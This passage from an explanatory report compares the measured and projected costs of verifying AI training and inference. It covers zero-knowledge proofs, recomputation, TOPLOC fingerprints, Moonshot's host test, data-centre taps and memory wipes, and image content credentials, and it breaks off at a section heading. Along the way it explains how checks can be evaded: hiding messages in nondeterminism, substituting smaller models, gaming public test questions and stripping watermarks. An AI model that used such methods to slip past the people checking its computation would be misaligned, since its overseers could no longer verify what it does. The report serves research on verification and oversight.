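The proof must also cover every intermediate value in the computation. In training, these include the gradients, which determine how each weight should change. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

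The prover then has to commit to these values. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a large set of data but lets the prover later reveal single entries and prove they were in the set. Making one requires processing all the data. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to about 1.1 gigabytes of data and proving one statement about it took 463 seconds on a high-end server.

No single improvement is likely to remove most of the time that proofs take. In Xia and colleagues' measurements of fine-tuning proofs on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took 47% of the time for a 64-token text but only 26% for a 2,048-token text (a token is a word or part of a word). They also made four engineering changes to zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's output. Some saved time and others added it, so the total fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Of the twenty hardware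 accelerators they reviewed, only three had been tested on any kind of neural network.

A completed proof can fail to cover what the developer actually did. Existing systems prove a whole-number version of the model, while the real training used floating-point numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this is acceptable for checking a model's answers but not its training, where the claim is about the operations the chips performed. Software errors are another risk. In the reworked zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested, a proof still passed after someone had changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

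### Measured costs

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves complete training steps, including the gradient calculations. Its published test used VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. Proving one step took 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied proofs of training to language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The system, now called VeriLoRA, proves a kind of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it trains small added tables of weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The proof still has to cover the computation through the whole model. Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, appeared in October 2026.

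| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to prove | Time for commitments | Time to verify | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | 882 s | 218 s | 0.13 s | Liang and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | 156–554 s | 1.9–3.7 s | Liao and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of the finished model | 13 billion | 131 s | About 30 minutes, once per model | Under 0.5 s | Liang and colleagues |

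The systems ran on different hardware and used different amounts of data per step, so the table does not reliably show which prover is faster. It does show that the developer does nearly all the computation in all three.

VeriLoRA's headline figure understates the time needed to prove a training step. Liao and colleagues tested batches of one example, while developers normally process many examples per step. The figure also excludes the commitments, which they timed separately. With the commitments included, one step took 278 seconds for the smallest model and 803 seconds for the slowest of the large ones.

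The 1,000-fold slowdown mentioned earlier comes from VeriLoRA. When Xia and colleagues ran the system themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was 5,000-fold for short texts and 11,100-fold for texts of 2,048 tokens. At these rates, proving a one-day fine-tuning run on the same hardware would take 14 to 30 years, instead of the three years implied by the 1,000-fold figure. A newer system, VFT, reportedly proves a similar step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four processors, but the size of its model is unknown.

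### A cheaper proof of a weaker claim

At 13 billion parameters, zkLLMPoT takes 131 seconds for a whole model, while VeriLoRA takes longer than that for a single step. The times differ mostly because the two systems prove different things.

In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word. The developer then commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the developer can't tune the model to suit them. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. The proof covers one pass through the model and leaves out the gradients and weight updates, so it requires the same amount of computation whether the training took a hundred steps or a million.

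Proving every step of a 10,000-step fine-tuning run on VeriLoRA's slowest model would take about 93 days, at 803 seconds per step. For a model of the same size, zkLLMPoT would take about half an hour for the commitment and a little over two minutes for the proof.

Little of the saving comes from faster cryptography. The older zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens at the same model size, or 0.39 seconds per token. zkLLMPoT took 131 seconds for 512 tokens, or 0.26 seconds per token. That is about a third less, and part of the gain may come from the shorter text, since some of the work grows faster than its length.

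An auditor could use zkLLMPoT to check that a model performs as advertised or treats two groups of people similarly, or to provide evidence that it has memorised a particular document. But Liang and colleagues state explicitly that their proof does not cover the training process, so it does not show how the developer obtained the weights. A model that was stolen, trained on illegal data, or trained with ten times the declared computing power would pass as easily as an honestly trained one with the same score.

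The 131 seconds is also a calculated total, not the measured time of a complete run. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added everything up according to the model's design.

### A projected overhead of 2–10%

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a plan for proving claims about a model's training. They project an overhead of 2–10%, which would add $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million training run. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times, which would bring the same run to $50 trillion.

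Their developer would commit to everything but prove only a small random part of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the developer fingerprints six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device that the auditor controls separately fingerprints the traffic between the computers.
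3. The auditor then picks steps and operations at random. The developer repeats the chosen operations and proves, without revealing the numbers, that the results match the fingerprints.

Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The $14,000 already assumes spot checks within the step, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate reduce the work by a factor of about 82,000. For each large matrix multiplication, the auditor checks 4,605 entries of the result. The chance of missing every wrong entry is about one in 10^20 if 1% of the entries are wrong, but 63% if only 0.01% are wrong.

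| Item | Projected cost for a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a much smaller model |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate for software not yet optimised |
| Proofs of randomly chosen operations | About $326,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Storing recent weights | Under $100,000 | Estimate |
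| Total | $2–10 million | |

Only the largest item comes from a measurement of training. The method needs determinism, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, because changing a single bit changes the fingerprint completely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors, which they forced to add numbers in a fixed order. This slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. They then applied the same percentages to a 405-billion-parameter model, of a kind that Meta trained on 16,384 processors.

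The larger run would probably have to split individual layers across several processors, which the small test did not do. The standard software for combining the partial results is either not repeatable at large sizes or loses at least 64% of its communication speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could add 6–10% to the time per step, but elsewhere say the effect is probably small because the processors can communicate and compute at the same time. They propose writing new software to avoid the problem, and the table leaves out this added time. The fingerprinting estimate of 0.5–1.5% also depends on better software, since a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3%.

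The $326,000 for proofs covers 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers and ten checks of complete steps. If a developer had falsified 1% of the steps, the ten complete checks would catch it less than 10% of the time, so the plan relies heavily on the smaller checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a worst-case budget of 500 to 1,000 complete checks, at $7 million to $14 million, to guard against a developer who might cheat in any way. Including this budget would raise the total from 2–10% to roughly 9–24%. They write that their cost tables use this larger budget, but the summary table uses the smaller one.

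Their network device has no price either. They count it as free for the developer because the auditor would supply it, but it still adds to the cost of checking. A suitable open design that can keep up with the traffic is one of thirteen problems they list as unsolved. The storage figure covers only the weights from the last 100 steps. To check an older step, the developer would have to keep far more data or rerun part of the training from an earlier checkpoint.

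A narrower claim, that a run stayed below a declared amount of computing, would again be cheaper to verify. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that $15,000 to $25,000 of checks would be enough, because a bigger model, more data or extra steps would leave obvious mismatches. The developer would still have to pay for the repeatable training and the fingerprints.

### Single-digit overhead as a threshold

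Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the overhead must be "low enough to be economically rational", by which they mean a single-digit percentage and not a doubling of the cost. This is a sensible design target, but it is based on an assumption about what developers would tolerate, and they offer no evidence for it. They don't cite a developer who accepted a 5% overhead or refused a 50% one, or a survey of what developers would accept.

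As with other checks, how much overhead a developer will accept depends on what it gets in return. A developer with no legal duty and no customer asking for a proof has little reason to accept even 0.1%. One that could not sell its model in a large market without a proof might accept 20%. A developer might also resist a 5% overhead if it alone had to bear it, but accept a higher one if it applied to all its competitors.

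The dollar figures also leave out delay. If a run normally takes 100 days, an 8% slowdown postpones the model by eight days, which could cost a company in a close race more than the extra computing does. But some developers already run deterministic systems for their own purposes, and they would pay much of the largest item in the table even without checking.

### Proving a random sample

Sampling can bring even these costs within reach. Suppose an AI company commits to every token its model produces, and that proving a token takes a million times as much computing as producing it. If the company sets aside 0.1% of its data centre for proofs, it can prove

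0.001 / 1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

of its output, or one token in a billion. A company that produces a trillion tokens a day would prove about 1,000 of them, chosen by the verifier. If 1% of the tokens came from a cheaper model than the one advertised, the sampling formula gives a chance of more than 99.99% of catching this within a day. A company that falsified only a billion tokens in total would escape 37% of the time.

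This calculation can underestimate the work of proving a token, because a language model produces each token from all the text before it. While answering a user, the model can reuse stored results from earlier in the conversation, so producing the next token takes little work, but the proof has to cover how those results were computed. After 10,000 tokens of conversation, proving the next one can therefore take about 10,000 times more work than estimated. The same 0.1% of the data centre would then prove only one token in ten trillion, or one every ten days. A 95% chance of catching the company that falsifies 1% of its output would require about 300 such proofs, which would take more than eight years.

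Xia and colleagues describe two newer systems, DeepProve and zkAgent, that avoid repeating this work by proving a whole generated sequence at once. One proof covers all 10,000 tokens and takes roughly as much computation as proving the last one, which brings the share of proven tokens back up to one in a billion.

This helps a lot if the false tokens are scattered, because almost any conversation the verifier picks will contain some. It helps much less if the company uses the cheaper model for entire conversations. The verifier still gets one proof every ten days, each with a 1% chance of landing on a false conversation, so reaching a 95% chance of detection still takes more than eight years.

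Lowering the overhead solves the problem more directly. Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of about 250- to 340-fold for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Even with a 1,000-fold slowdown, the company could prove 100 whole conversations a day, and the verifier would have a 95% chance of detection within about three days.

In published research, whole-sequence proofs have not yet been produced for models as large as the leading ones. DeepProve's reported results are for models of up to 270 million parameters, and it failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration that Xia and colleagues tried. They also list a system called Attestable, which, according to a company blog post, proves 53 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one processor. If that figure is right, proving a model's output would take far less computation than any of these calculations assume.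 A provider could still choose weights that make most of a large model redundant, run the equivalent of a much smaller model and produce valid proofs.

The token calculation does not carry over directly to training, because a billionth of a 100,000-step run is one ten-thousandth of a step. A verifier with this budget could never check a complete step, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues break each step into separately provable operations and have the developer fingerprint the results in advance.

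### Use by developers and regulators

No developer or regulator appears to have used a zero-knowledge proof to check the training of a large model. The systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed in November 2026 are mostly research prototypes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no technical means of checking claims about training existed. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than about 10^25 operations, but regulators rely on developers' reports of how much computing they used.

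Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' own design is still at the specification stage, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. They say nobody has yet proved the gradient calculation of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that real training uses, and their first goal is a model of just one million parameters. They call this the riskiest part of the plan because failure would mean redesigning the method. The plan covers only the initial training of conventional models. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They acknowledge that leading models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs.

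A full proof costs 500,000 times as much as training, which is beyond any plausible budget and enough to explain why nobody uses one. Its lack of use therefore reveals very little about how much a developer would pay, because a developer willing to pay 5% and one unwilling to pay anything would both refuse. The limited use of cheaper methods is also hard to interpret, because proof-of-learning exposes the weights and data and may not be sound, while zkLLMPoT is only two months old and doesn't prove anything about training. Until someone builds a sound and private proof that adds a few percent to the cost, or a regulator demands one, it will be unclear whether developers are deterred by the price or simply not interested.

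## Recomputing a sample: what is in use and what is proposed

Developers have not adopted recomputation for checking training, but at least two AI companies use it, or something close to it, to check whether other people's computers are running a finished model correctly. Researchers have also proposed it for whole data centres, so that rival governments could check whether each other's AI projects comply with an agreement. The checks in use add very little to the cost of the original computation. Some of the proposed checks might not add much more, so cost may not be what is preventing their adoption.

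### How it works

Checking a finished model works much like replaying training checkpoints. The prover commits to the model, the code and the settings, and records the inputs and outputs of every job, including any random numbers the job used. The verifier later picks some jobs at random, reruns them on a computer it trusts and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

Rerunning a language model to check an answer can take far less processor time than generating the answer did. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can put all the tokens through the model in a single pass. Training can't be sped up this way, because it already handles many tokens at once and each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Rerunning 1% of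 the training steps takes about 1% of the original computation.

### Why honest runs differ

The comparison has the same rounding problem as proof-of-learning, because honest runs differ when the processor adds numbers in a different order. A commercial server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, so the batch size depends on how many requests other customers are sending. The batch size affects how the software divides up its sums, which changes the order of addition. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that varying batch sizes are the main reason nearly all language model services can answer identical requests differently.

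In training, the problem has another cause. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its model, traces it mainly to the part of each training step that calculates how to adjust the weights, where many processor units add their results to the same place in memory.

These differences are tiny at first, but one can change which word the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that if honest results vary unpredictably, a dishonest prover can blame the hardware for a mismatch. It can also hide messages in the variation. The verifier can either accept small differences, as proof-of-learning does, or require deterministic computation, so that a rerun matches bit for bit.

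### What determinism costs in production

Determinism added substantial overhead until recently. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and 61.5% for the method that Thinking Machines had published shortly before.

Two much lower figures now circulate. One is 5%, from a single sentence in *Interaction Models*, Thinking Machines' May 2026 announcement of a 276-billion-parameter model. It covers software that produces the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. The sentence gives the overhead as "minimal (<5%)", so 5% is an upper limit. The announcement doesn't say how the company measured the overhead, which depends heavily on what the software is compared with. According to a footnote, the deterministic version was faster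 than the ordinary one for a while because the engineers had also rewritten how the processors communicate.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes DeepSeek's deterministic software as having "minimal performance overhead". It gives no percentage but explains where the overhead would come from. Software normally spreads the work on one long text over several units of the processor, which changes the order of the additions. DeepSeek wrote two versions of the routine, one that spreads the work and one that doesn't, and made both add in the same order. It calls the remaining overhead negligible. For multiplying large tables of numbers, DeepSeek mostly stopped using another way of splitting the work. It reports that the replacement is as fast or faster "in most major scenarios", which implies that it is slower in some.

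Both companies were reporting on their own software, but their numbers are plausible because they fit the 1.6% to 8.2% slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured when they trained a much smaller model deterministically.

Neither company adopted determinism to let outsiders check its work. Thinking Machines wanted training to be stable and easier to debug, and DeepSeek gives similar reasons. Engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have worked on the same problem with university researchers. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses bit-for-bit comparison to find faults in the training of production models.

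### Activation fingerprints at Prime Intellect

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on strangers' computers. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and run the model to generate attempts at maths and coding problems, which Prime Intellect's own cluster then used to update the model. Contributors earned rewards for their work, so they could have profited by secretly running a smaller or compressed model.

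The company guards against this with TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to work without determinism. A model computes each token from intermediate numbers called activations. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's computer encodes the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer in a 258-byte record. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones, so two computers that run the model correctly should produce nearly the same record. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass, computes its own 128 numbers and accepts the text if the differences stay within fixed limits.

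Ong and colleagues tested this on several models, two types of graphics processor and different versions of the underlying software. Under one of their measures, the verifier rejects a text if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ substantially in size. In honest runs, at most 28 did. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as always to praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, nearly all did. The method made no errors in these tests. The researchers chose the limits partly from the same experiments' results, which usually makes a method look more accurate than it is, but the gap between honest and altered runs is wide.

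The gap is much narrower for subtler changes. Ong and colleagues say that the method may not reliably distinguish a model running in 8-bit arithmetic from one running in 16-bit unless both sides use the same set-up, and that slight retraining is hard to detect. The fingerprints also don't show that the large model chose the words, since a contributor could generate the text with a smaller model and use the large one only for the fingerprints.

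Prime Intellect therefore added other checks. If a small model wrote the text, the large model will assign low probability to many of the words, which leaves a recognisable statistical pattern. Contributors could save computation by cutting answers short, so the verifier checks that the model gave at least a 10% probability to stopping where the answer stopped. To prevent contributors from picking easy problems, a formula assigns problems based on the contributor's address and the number of answers already submitted, and the verifier can repeat the calculation.

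According to Jaghouar and colleagues, making the fingerprints slows a contributor's computer by about 1%. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, so checking every answer would take as little as another 1%. In practice the company checks a random subset, usually within a minute, while collecting enough answers for each cycle takes more than 20 minutes. Fingerprinting and checking together therefore add around 2% at most to the original computation, provided that checking runs near its top speed.

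Prime Intellect runs the verifying computers and pays for them, while contributors bear the 1% slowdown. If a batch of answers fails, the company discards it, penalises the contributor and removes the contributor's computer from the pool, all without needing a court or regulator. The checks expose almost no confidential information, because Prime Intellect sent out the model and the problems and later published both.

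### Moonshot's test for companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host the models and sell access to them. Users complained that Kimi scored worse than advertised. Moonshot investigated and found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts' services. It released a test in 2025. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test as a way for customers to choose a host on performance as well as cost and speed.

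This check is looser than strict recomputation. It sends the same requests to the host and to Moonshot's own service and compares how the model behaves, but the text doesn't have to be identical. The original version used about 4,000 requests to test whether the model called outside tools, such as a search engine, at the right moments and in the right format. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation for a program that runs the test, gives a similarity score of 0.73 as the rough pass mark.

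Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version with six parts. One checks that the host enforces the right settings. Another uses problems from a mathematics competition, because their long answers expose errors that short tests miss, including those caused by compressing the model. All six parts together took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, or about 240 processor-hours. A host with 1,000 processors uses 720,000 processor-hours in a 30-day month, so a monthly test would add about 0.03% to its computing. That amount stays the same however much the host sells, whereas the computing TOPLOC requires grows with every token.

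Moonshot pays for its own runs of the test. It has published most of the code, so a host or customer can also run the test at its own expense. A host that fails faces bad publicity, since Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard, but the company announced no fines or bans. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find problems before customers do.

The best-documented failure was an honest mistake. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the test on vLLM, another open-source program for running models. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls, and the vLLM version made 218. One cause was that vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn to answer. After the engineer and Moonshot fixed this and another formatting fault, the vLLM version made about 1,000 successful calls. A customer could not easily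 have found the cause, and the host would have had no reason to hide it.

A good result can also be worth money to a host. The hosting company Fireworks AI says in *The Benchmark Gap* that its version of Kimi K2.5 matched Moonshot's official service on the test. The economic models predict that a firm that expects to do well will publicize its result in this way. Moonshot has a commercial interest too, because it competes with the hosts it tests and tells readers that its own service performs better.

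The test is much better at catching mistakes than fraud, because most of the questions are public and a host that recognised them could treat them differently from ordinary requests. TOPLOC is harder to evade this way because the contributor doesn't know which of its real jobs the verifier will check.

### Other designs for buyers

Several designs from 2026 would extend recomputation to other purchases of computing. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which the company running a model puts down a deposit and publishes a signed receipt for each answer. If someone challenges an answer, the system runs the request again. The two results must match exactly, so both runs must use the same type of processor.

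*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is about customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. The company divides the model into blocks of layers and gives the customer fingerprints of the numbers that pass between the blocks. The customer can later choose any block and any training steps to check. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that can prove what code it is running, then recomputes only those steps for that block. This avoids the exposure that comes with proof-of-learning, as long as both sides trust the enclave.

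*OVIG* (2026) stays closer to proof-of-learning. A committee reruns chosen intervals of a training run on its own processors and allows for the small differences that occur between machines even when the prover is honest. Longer intervals let the prover provide fewer saved states but make the check coarser.

### Checking what a data centre computes

The most ambitious proposals concern agreements between governments, for example not to train models above a certain size. Here the prover may be a state with strong reasons to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification that could each work alone: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Only the last three need little new technology. The researchers expect that a determined state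 could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the underlying logic as accounting. Inspectors establish how many chips a data centre has and verify what the chips did for most of their working hours. The data centre passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

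**Network taps and replay.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that carries information in or out of a cluster. The taps record only fingerprints of the traffic. An auditor can later pick some of these fingerprints and require the owner to send the original data to a separate facility, where a replay server reruns the jobs and checks that they produce the same traffic.

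The replay server can be small. Suppose it has 1% of the site's computing power, and each rerun takes ten times as much computing as the original because the server uses different chips. It can then replay one job in 1,000. By the sampling formula, an owner that runs 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that runs 3,000 has a 95% chance. That is enough only if no single job can achieve much, so an agreement would also have to limit the size of each job. Someone would also have to decide whether the rerun program was permitted, since a matching result shows only that the owner described its work truthfully.

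Exposure is the harder problem, because the replay server needs the model, the code and users' prompts, and an owner will worry that a rival's server might leak them. Cankaya has estimated that physical isolation could limit secret leaks to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. At one kilobit per second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But that rate would still leak almost 11 megabytes a day, or several thousand pages of text, which is enough to expose a valuable research idea or a user's private messages.

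**Bandwidth limits.** A group of chips answering questions sends and receives little more than text, while a group training a model normally has to exchange updates to all of the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack of chips would take about 28 hours to send an update to a trillion one-byte weights. The verifier would not need to see any code or data. However, researchers are improving training methods that communicate less often, which could make the limit less effective, and services that handle video would need a higher limit.

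**Memory wipes.** If inspectors could regularly erase everything in a rack's memory, a hidden training run would keep losing its progress. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, explains how to do this without trusting the owner's hardware. Inspectors send enough random numbers to fill the memory, then ask for them back. The owner can return them all only if they have overwritten what was there. The goal is a wipe that takes minutes, but in a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. At that speed, a rack wiped after each day of work would lose half its computing time. Keeping storage drives outside the rack might cut the wipe to about 43 minutes and the loss to 3%.

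**Tamper-resistant hardware.** Engineers could also put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, trusted processor that monitors what the chip does. The enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that, with strong political support, one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Little progress was visible by August 2026.

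Few of the cost figures for these proposals come from measurements:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic computing | Under 5% overhead | Reported by Thinking Machines for its own system |
| Replay server | 1% of the site's computing | Assumption |
| Isolating the replay server | Under 1% of the site's cost | Cankaya's estimate |
| Demonstration device for network taps | A small team of engineers for a few months | Forecast by Cankaya and colleagues |
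| Wiping one rack's memory | About 24 hours | Amodo Design's first test |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Under two years of development | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart |

### Cost or a missing customer

If these guesses are right, determinism, a replay server and its isolation would together raise the cost of a data centre's work by up to about 7%. This is more than Prime Intellect pays, but still in the single-digit range that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues thought developers might accept. A developer that already runs deterministic software would pay much less. Memory wipes, however, take 24 hours per rack, which is clearly too long to do them often.

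The two groups differ much more in who wants the check. Prime Intellect pays for the check because false answers would spoil the model it is training, and Moonshot pays because users blame Kimi for its hosts' mistakes. Both can act on a bad result immediately. A data centre's owner would bear most of the expense and the risk to its secrets, while other countries would benefit. No treaty or law requires the owner to accept the check.

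The missing customer is only part of the explanation, because the proposals also have to meet a higher standard. A contributor who cheats Prime Intellect gains a small reward, and the company can tolerate a few false answers. A government that hides even one training run might gain a military advantage. A check with TOPLOC's weaknesses would therefore be useless against a government, though acceptable for Prime Intellect. Secrecy requirements also differ, since Prime Intellect and Moonshot check models whose weights are public.

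Customers of closed models would benefit from knowing that they are getting the model they pay for. Fingerprints like TOPLOC's would add little overhead for the provider, but customers can't check them because they don't have the weights to rerun the model. Secure hardware could attest to the provider's computation instead. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that cloud companies already sell such hardware, but that Google's and Amazon's main AI services don't offer customers this kind of proof, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document nothing similar. It estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. The remaining work is mostly integration, and nobody has published what that would cost. Since the hardware is already on sale, the lack of such proof suggests that customers aren't asking for it or that providers see no gain in offering it.

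Developers' response to the falling overhead of determinism suggests the same thing. The reported overhead fell from 61.5% to under 5% in about eight months, but no leading developer appears to have responded by letting outsiders recompute its work. The figures come from different systems, and eight months is a short time in which to expect a new practice. Still, the economic models predict this result when the party that pays is not the one that benefits.

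Perhaps governments don't ask for verification because the technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart note that good verification methods have helped bring about international agreements before, so a working tap or replay server might lead governments to ask for verification. If so, development costs would matter more than the cost of running the checks. But Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to build a demonstration device in only a few months, a trivial expense compared with a large data centre, although a device that could withstand a hostile state would take far longer.

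Governments could also start without any of this technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres and counting chips, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as ready to use. No pair of rival governments has agreed to either measure for AI, and the price of a replay server can't explain that, because neither requires one.

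## Field tests of labels on AI-made images and video

Labels on AI-made images and video are much easier to study than data-centre checks because companies already use them at scale. Anyone with an account can make a picture with an AI tool, post it and see whether the platform labels it. Journalists have done this hundreds of times, and platforms failed to label a large share of the posts even when nobody was trying to evade labelling.

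### How a file gets a credential and loses it

The signed record in a Content Credential is called a manifest. C2PA (2025), in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, says it must list the tool's actions, such as "created" or "edited", and contain a hash, the cryptographic fingerprint that ties the record to the file. The signature relies on the same type of certificate that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites, but C2PA keeps its own list of the authorities that may issue them. The tool can add a timestamp from an independent service so that people can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

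If somebody opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program makes a new manifest and lists the original picture as an "ingredient". Ingredients can also include the pictures in a collage or the prompt given to an AI system. A viewer can follow this chain back to the start if every tool used supported the standard.

Content Credentials are often lost or invalidated when someone uploads a file. Platforms usually show smaller, compressed copies of a picture, and software that doesn't support Content Credentials tends to drop the manifest when making them. Even if the manifest survives, its hash no longer matches the compressed copy. A platform could sign a new manifest that declares the compression, but it would need its own certificate. It could also read the manifest on upload and store the result in its database. This would let it label the picture on its own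 site, but the record wouldn't carry over if someone downloaded the picture and posted it elsewhere.

Users can unintentionally keep platforms from labeling AI-made content. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-made video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Cropping also got around the labels.

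C2PA supports two ways of finding a lost manifest. In the first, the tool hides an identifying number in the picture as a watermark and stores a copy of the manifest online. A checker can then read the number from a compressed copy of the picture and look up the manifest. The second uses a perceptual fingerprint, which, unlike a hash, changes little or not at all when a picture is resized. The checker computes the picture's fingerprint and searches a database for similar ones. Different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match.

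In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) compared these methods for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA. They recommend combining signed manifests with watermarks. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for results shown to the public, and expensive at scale, since a video may need one for every frame as well as for the sound. They also cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. A public detector can make removal easier, because an attacker can keep altering a picture until the detector stops finding the watermark.

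### Who has to pay

The first requirements fall on the maker of an AI tool or camera. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide by the certificate seller SSL.com, describes a legal agreement with C2PA, a technical evaluation, and a document explaining how the product generates, stores and protects its keys. The guide mentions no fee. SSL.com's free tier removes a later expense, but the maker must still meet these requirements.

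The free certificate covers the lower of two security levels and lasts a year. SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* says the certificate comes with 2,500 timestamps a year, while Grove puts the number at 10,000. The smaller number is enough for about seven files a day, so a popular image generator would use it up quickly. SSL.com publishes no price for its higher tier. DigiCert, another certificate seller, tells customers to contact an account representative.

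Signing files every day also takes staff and equipment. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) lists the work, including protecting keys, renewing certificates, monitoring the service and keeping up with changes to the standard. Shanley was writing for DigiCert, which sells a service that does this work, but the list is plausible. Camera makers may also need better hardware. Young and colleagues argue that an offline camera can't produce highly reliable records unless a secure enclave protects its signing key.

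A platform has to preserve the manifest, read it and display a label. Free, open-source software can read manifests, but the platform must build the software into its upload system and decide what users will see.

| Who pays | What for | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker or camera maker | Conformance evaluation | None |
| Toolmaker or camera maker | Signing certificate | Free at the lower security level from SSL.com; otherwise on request |
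| Toolmaker or camera maker | Timestamps | 2,500 or 10,000 a year free from SSL.com |
| Toolmaker or camera maker | Running the signing service, watermarks and manifest storage | None |
| Platform | Preserving, reading and displaying records | None, though software for reading them is free |
| Viewer | Checking a file on a public website | Free |

Platforms appear to have published nothing about what their share of the work costs, so cost and adoption cannot be compared directly. But the large platforms all face much the same task, so differences in how well they do it are still informative.

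### The audits of five platforms

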